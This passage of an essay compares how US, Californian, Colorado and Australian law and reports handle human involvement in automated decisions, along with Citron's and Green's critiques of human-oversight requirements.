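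The test covers what the software allows a physician to do, so a hospital could satisfy it even if its physicians never open the explanation. That is a weakness if the aim is to ensure that people decide. The practical advantage is that a regulator can inspect a screen before the product goes on sale, when the habits of future users are still unknown.

American device law also permits replacement. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. It analyses images using machine learning and is not an expert system. In a trial with 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. This is close to the evidence of competence that Moor wanted. A program that decides has to pass the agency's review, which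 one that only advises may avoid.

### Discipline and dismissal in California

California applied a similar idea to employment with SB 947, which its governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025, as Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) recounts.

Under the act, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

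When the employer announces a decision based primarily on the system, it must also give the employee a written notice that states this, confirms that a person reviewed the decision, and names a human contact. The employee can ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

A reviewer may corroborate the output with the data that went into it, or with other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. Checking only the input data is a weak test because it may not reveal errors in that data. Suppose a warehouse's system recommends dismissing a worker whose scanner recorded no activity for 40 minutes on each of three days. A reviewer who checks only the scanner's log will find the same gaps and confirm the recommendation, but might learn from the worker's colleagues that the scanner's battery kept failing.

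An earlier version of the bill would have prevented this. According to a California Legislature analysis, it required an independent human investigation even when a system's output only assisted such a decision. Employers would have had to investigate far more cases, including many in which the software played a small part.

The legislature also removed the "deactivation" of workers from the decisions the bill covered, and dropped workers' own right to sue, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors will enforce the act, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. App drivers in California are generally independent contractors, so the act would probably not help people in the position of Uber's French drivers.

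The act does not define "primarily". A manager could say that the system's score was only one of several factors, and nobody else can see how much weight she gave it. The drafters partly addressed this by shifting the burden of proof. Once somebody has shown that the employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must show that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Employers therefore have a reason to record what else they considered.

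It is also unclear whether the act covers a simple expert system. It applies to processes that derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, and it defines artificial intelligence as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. An inference engine does this in the ordinary sense of "infer". But an employer could argue that a program with one rule, that three late arrivals lead to dismissal, falls into none of the four categories, although it would be odd for a law against leaving dismissals to machines to exempt the simplest programs.

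Colorado sets a lower threshold. Its act on automated decision-making, which applies from January 2027, covers technology that materially influences an important decision, such as one about a job or a loan. The state passed the act in 2026 to replace a broader 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The act mainly requires companies to tell people about the technology and let them seek human review of an unfavourable outcome, so a company may use the technology heavily as long as it offers that review.

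### Discretion in Australian public administration

In 2004, Australia's Administrative Review Council, which then advised the government on administrative law, published *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision Making*, a report setting out 27 principles for using expert systems. The Council started with what kind of decision the law required, rather than how much a person contributed to it.

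The council thought that an expert system should generally make a decision itself only if the decision involved no discretion. A program can apply a law that gives a pension to everyone over 67 with less than a certain income, but it should not decide whether to waive a debt under a law that an official "may" do so in special circumstances.

Administrative law generally requires an official who has discretion to consider each case on its merits. The official acts unlawfully by applying a policy so rigidly that nothing could change the outcome. If parliament allows debts to be waived in special circumstances, a program that waives them only for illness, bereavement and natural disaster denies claimants with any other special circumstance the consideration that parliament gave them.

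The council accepted that an expert system may help an official exercise discretion, but not steer the official towards a particular outcome. This principle restricts systems that advise officials as well as those that replace them. It would allow a program to show the official the relevant law, the facts and a list of matters to consider, but not to display a recommendation such as "refuse". Most advisory expert systems would break this rule, including the Dutch welfare system that drafted sanctions before officials had weighed the claimant's circumstances.

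The distinction works less well for decisions that leave no discretion but still need judgement. Australia pays different social security rates to single people and members of a couple. Legally, there is a right answer to whether two people are a couple, so the official has no choice about the outcome. But finding that answer means weighing their finances, household, social life and commitment to each other, and a program could easily get it wrong. Robodebt shows the same limitation. What somebody earned in a fortnight is a matter of fact, so a ban on automating discretion would not have stopped the scheme, although other principles in the report, such as the need for legal authority, should have.

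The council also wanted any system that makes decisions itself to have parliament's authorisation, which several Australian statutes give. Under the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the department can arrange for computer programs to make any decision that the head could make, and the law treats the program's decision as the head's own. The Migration Act 1958 has a similar provision for the minister, and also lets the minister substitute a more favourable decision if the program was not working correctly. Provisions like these establish who is legally responsible for the decision. They cover decisions that involve discretion as well as those that don't, so they permit more than the council recommended.

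Without such a provision, a computer's output may have no legal force. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the tax office had sent a taxpayer a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, described as including interest. He borrowed the money and paid, but the tax office then demanded the interest separately. An officer had entered some details into a computer, which produced the letter from a template, but the officer had not decided to waive any interest.

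Two of the three judges in the Federal Court ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached, so there was no decision to waive the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the law's idea of a decision had to keep up with how governments now work. He pointed out that complex decisions without human mental processes were becoming ordinary.

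The majority's view resembles Searle's Chinese room argument, since the right symbols came out without anyone meaning them. But reserving decisions for minds protected the tax office rather than the taxpayer, because the office could in effect disown its computer's answer about interest. Air Canada, by contrast, could not disown its chatbot's answer about fares. If the same reasoning applied to an unfavourable letter, an agency could send someone a computer's refusal and then argue that there was no decision for a court to review. Justice Kerr's approach avoids this and gives agencies a reason to check what their computers send out.

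Australia has been considering a general law on automated government decisions since the royal commission on Robodebt called for one in 2023. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on a common framework in late 2024, and in 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, put forward a private bill on the subject. From 10 December 2026, a narrower reform will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to disclose in their privacy policies when a program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making such a decision, so an organisation can't avoid it by having an official sign the final decision.

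### How the tests compare

| Law or report | What triggers the rule | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | A significant decision rests "solely" on automated processing | A ban with three exceptions |
| Britain, since February 2026 | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Permission with safeguards, and a near-ban for sensitive data |
| US law on medical software | A professional cannot independently review the basis for a recommendation | Regulation as a medical device |
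| California, SB 947 | An employer relies "solely" or "primarily" on a system to discipline or dismiss | A ban for "solely", human corroboration and notice for "primarily" |
| Australian report of 2004 | The law gives the decision maker discretion | A person should decide, without a program steering the outcome |

Suppose an official looks at a program's recommendation for six seconds and approves it. Read literally, "solely" would not apply, because a person took part. The European guidelines and the British definition avoid that result by counting only meaningful human involvement, but somebody then has to find out what the person did. "Primarily" would plainly apply if the case were a dismissal in California. It would also apply to a manager who thinks hard for an hour and then follows the program because she finds its evidence the most convincing, even though she has surely made a decision.

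The test of discretion doesn't depend on the official's behaviour, so an agency can apply it before it builds anything. Its weakness is that it has little to do with accuracy. An agency could let a program decide thousands of cases by a wrong rule, but couldn't let a very good program decide cases that officials handle badly.

None of these tests directly measures whether a person improves the decisions. An organisation can meet them all with a conscientious reviewer who overrules the program when it is right, and it could break Article 22 with a program that makes fewer mistakes than any official would. Lawmakers may have good reasons for accepting this, but they would have to be reasons other than accuracy.

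### Citron's and Green's criticisms

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, doubted that a human in the process would protect people from rule-based systems. Her paper *Technological Due Process* (2008) examined computer programs that decided who qualified for public benefits. Programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's system between 2004 and 2007. One rule denied medical coverage to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in the law.

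Nobody had voted for these rules. Nor had anyone invited the public to comment on them, as American agencies normally must before they change policy. The programmers had mistranslated the existing law and, in effect, made new law. An official who reviewed a single case would have had trouble noticing the error, because the program applied the wrong rule to everyone and its results looked consistent.

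Citron argued that people's tendency to trust computers also weakens the hearings at which people challenge decisions. If the hearing officer assumes that the computer is right, the claimant has to disprove a calculation that she can't see. Citron proposed making systems record the rules behind each decision, teaching hearing officers that the systems make mistakes, and requiring the officers to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. Citron also recommended against automating policies that call for discretion. These proposals are meant to repair human review, and several resemble the audit trails and tests that Australia's guides recommend.

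In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. All of them depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, and Green concluded that the evidence does not support the assumption that they can.

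Green argues that these policies can also make matters worse, because requiring oversight reassures the public and so makes it easier for an agency to introduce a program that is not good enough to use. When the program fails, the official who approved its output takes the blame, as in Elish's "moral crumple zone".

Green proposed that before using a program, an agency should have to justify the choice and produce evidence that its particular form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives could then reject the proposal. This would have been a serious obstacle to Robodebt, whose owners could not have shown that averaging was lawful or that anyone was checking the debts. The requirement would also be expensive to meet. A small council with one program for parking permits can hardly afford to run an experiment on its clerks, so the requirement makes most sense for decisions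 that are serious or very numerous.

Much of the evidence Green relies on concerns people who receive a statistical prediction before they decide. It bears less directly on people who hear complaints after a decision, which is where the case for human involvement is strongest.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), long before expert systems reached benefit offices, the US Supreme Court held that New York could not stop welfare payments without first giving recipients a hearing. The state had been stopping payments before recipients could speak to the person who decided. The court reasoned that many recipients could not write well enough to make their case on paper, and that a caseworker's summary was a poor substitute because the caseworker had often proposed stopping the payments. It also required the decision maker to be impartial and to state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind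 it.

A claimant at such a hearing can raise facts that no form asked about. The cook who resigned because her restaurant had stopped paying her could explain this in a sentence. A written reason lets her see whether the official understood, and gives an appeal body something to examine. She also needs access to someone with the power to change the result, and a helpline employee who can only read out the computer's answer lacks that power.

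A hearing after a complaint also uses reviewers more efficiently than a check on every case. Suppose the bank's program refuses 800 people a month, 40 of them wrongly, and an officer reviewing refusals catches 40% of the wrong ones but also overturns 3% of the right ones. If she reviewed all 800, she would correct 16 mistakes and make about 23 new ones. If 100 people complained, 30 of them wrongly refused, and she reviewed only their cases with the same skill, she would correct 12 mistakes and make about two. She would probably do better than that, because a complainant can show her the hospital's letter.

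This supports the right in Article 22, which Britain has kept, to obtain human intervention and contest a decision. It gives less support to requiring a person to approve every decision before it takes effect. An exception would be a decision that causes immediate harm, such as blocking a driver's account, because a hearing three weeks later may come too late for the driver to pay that month's rent.

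The bank can't use complaints to find the ten people whom the program wrongly refused and who said nothing. A notice that names a person to contact, like the one California will require, should lead some of them to ask, and the bank could find some of the others by random sampling.
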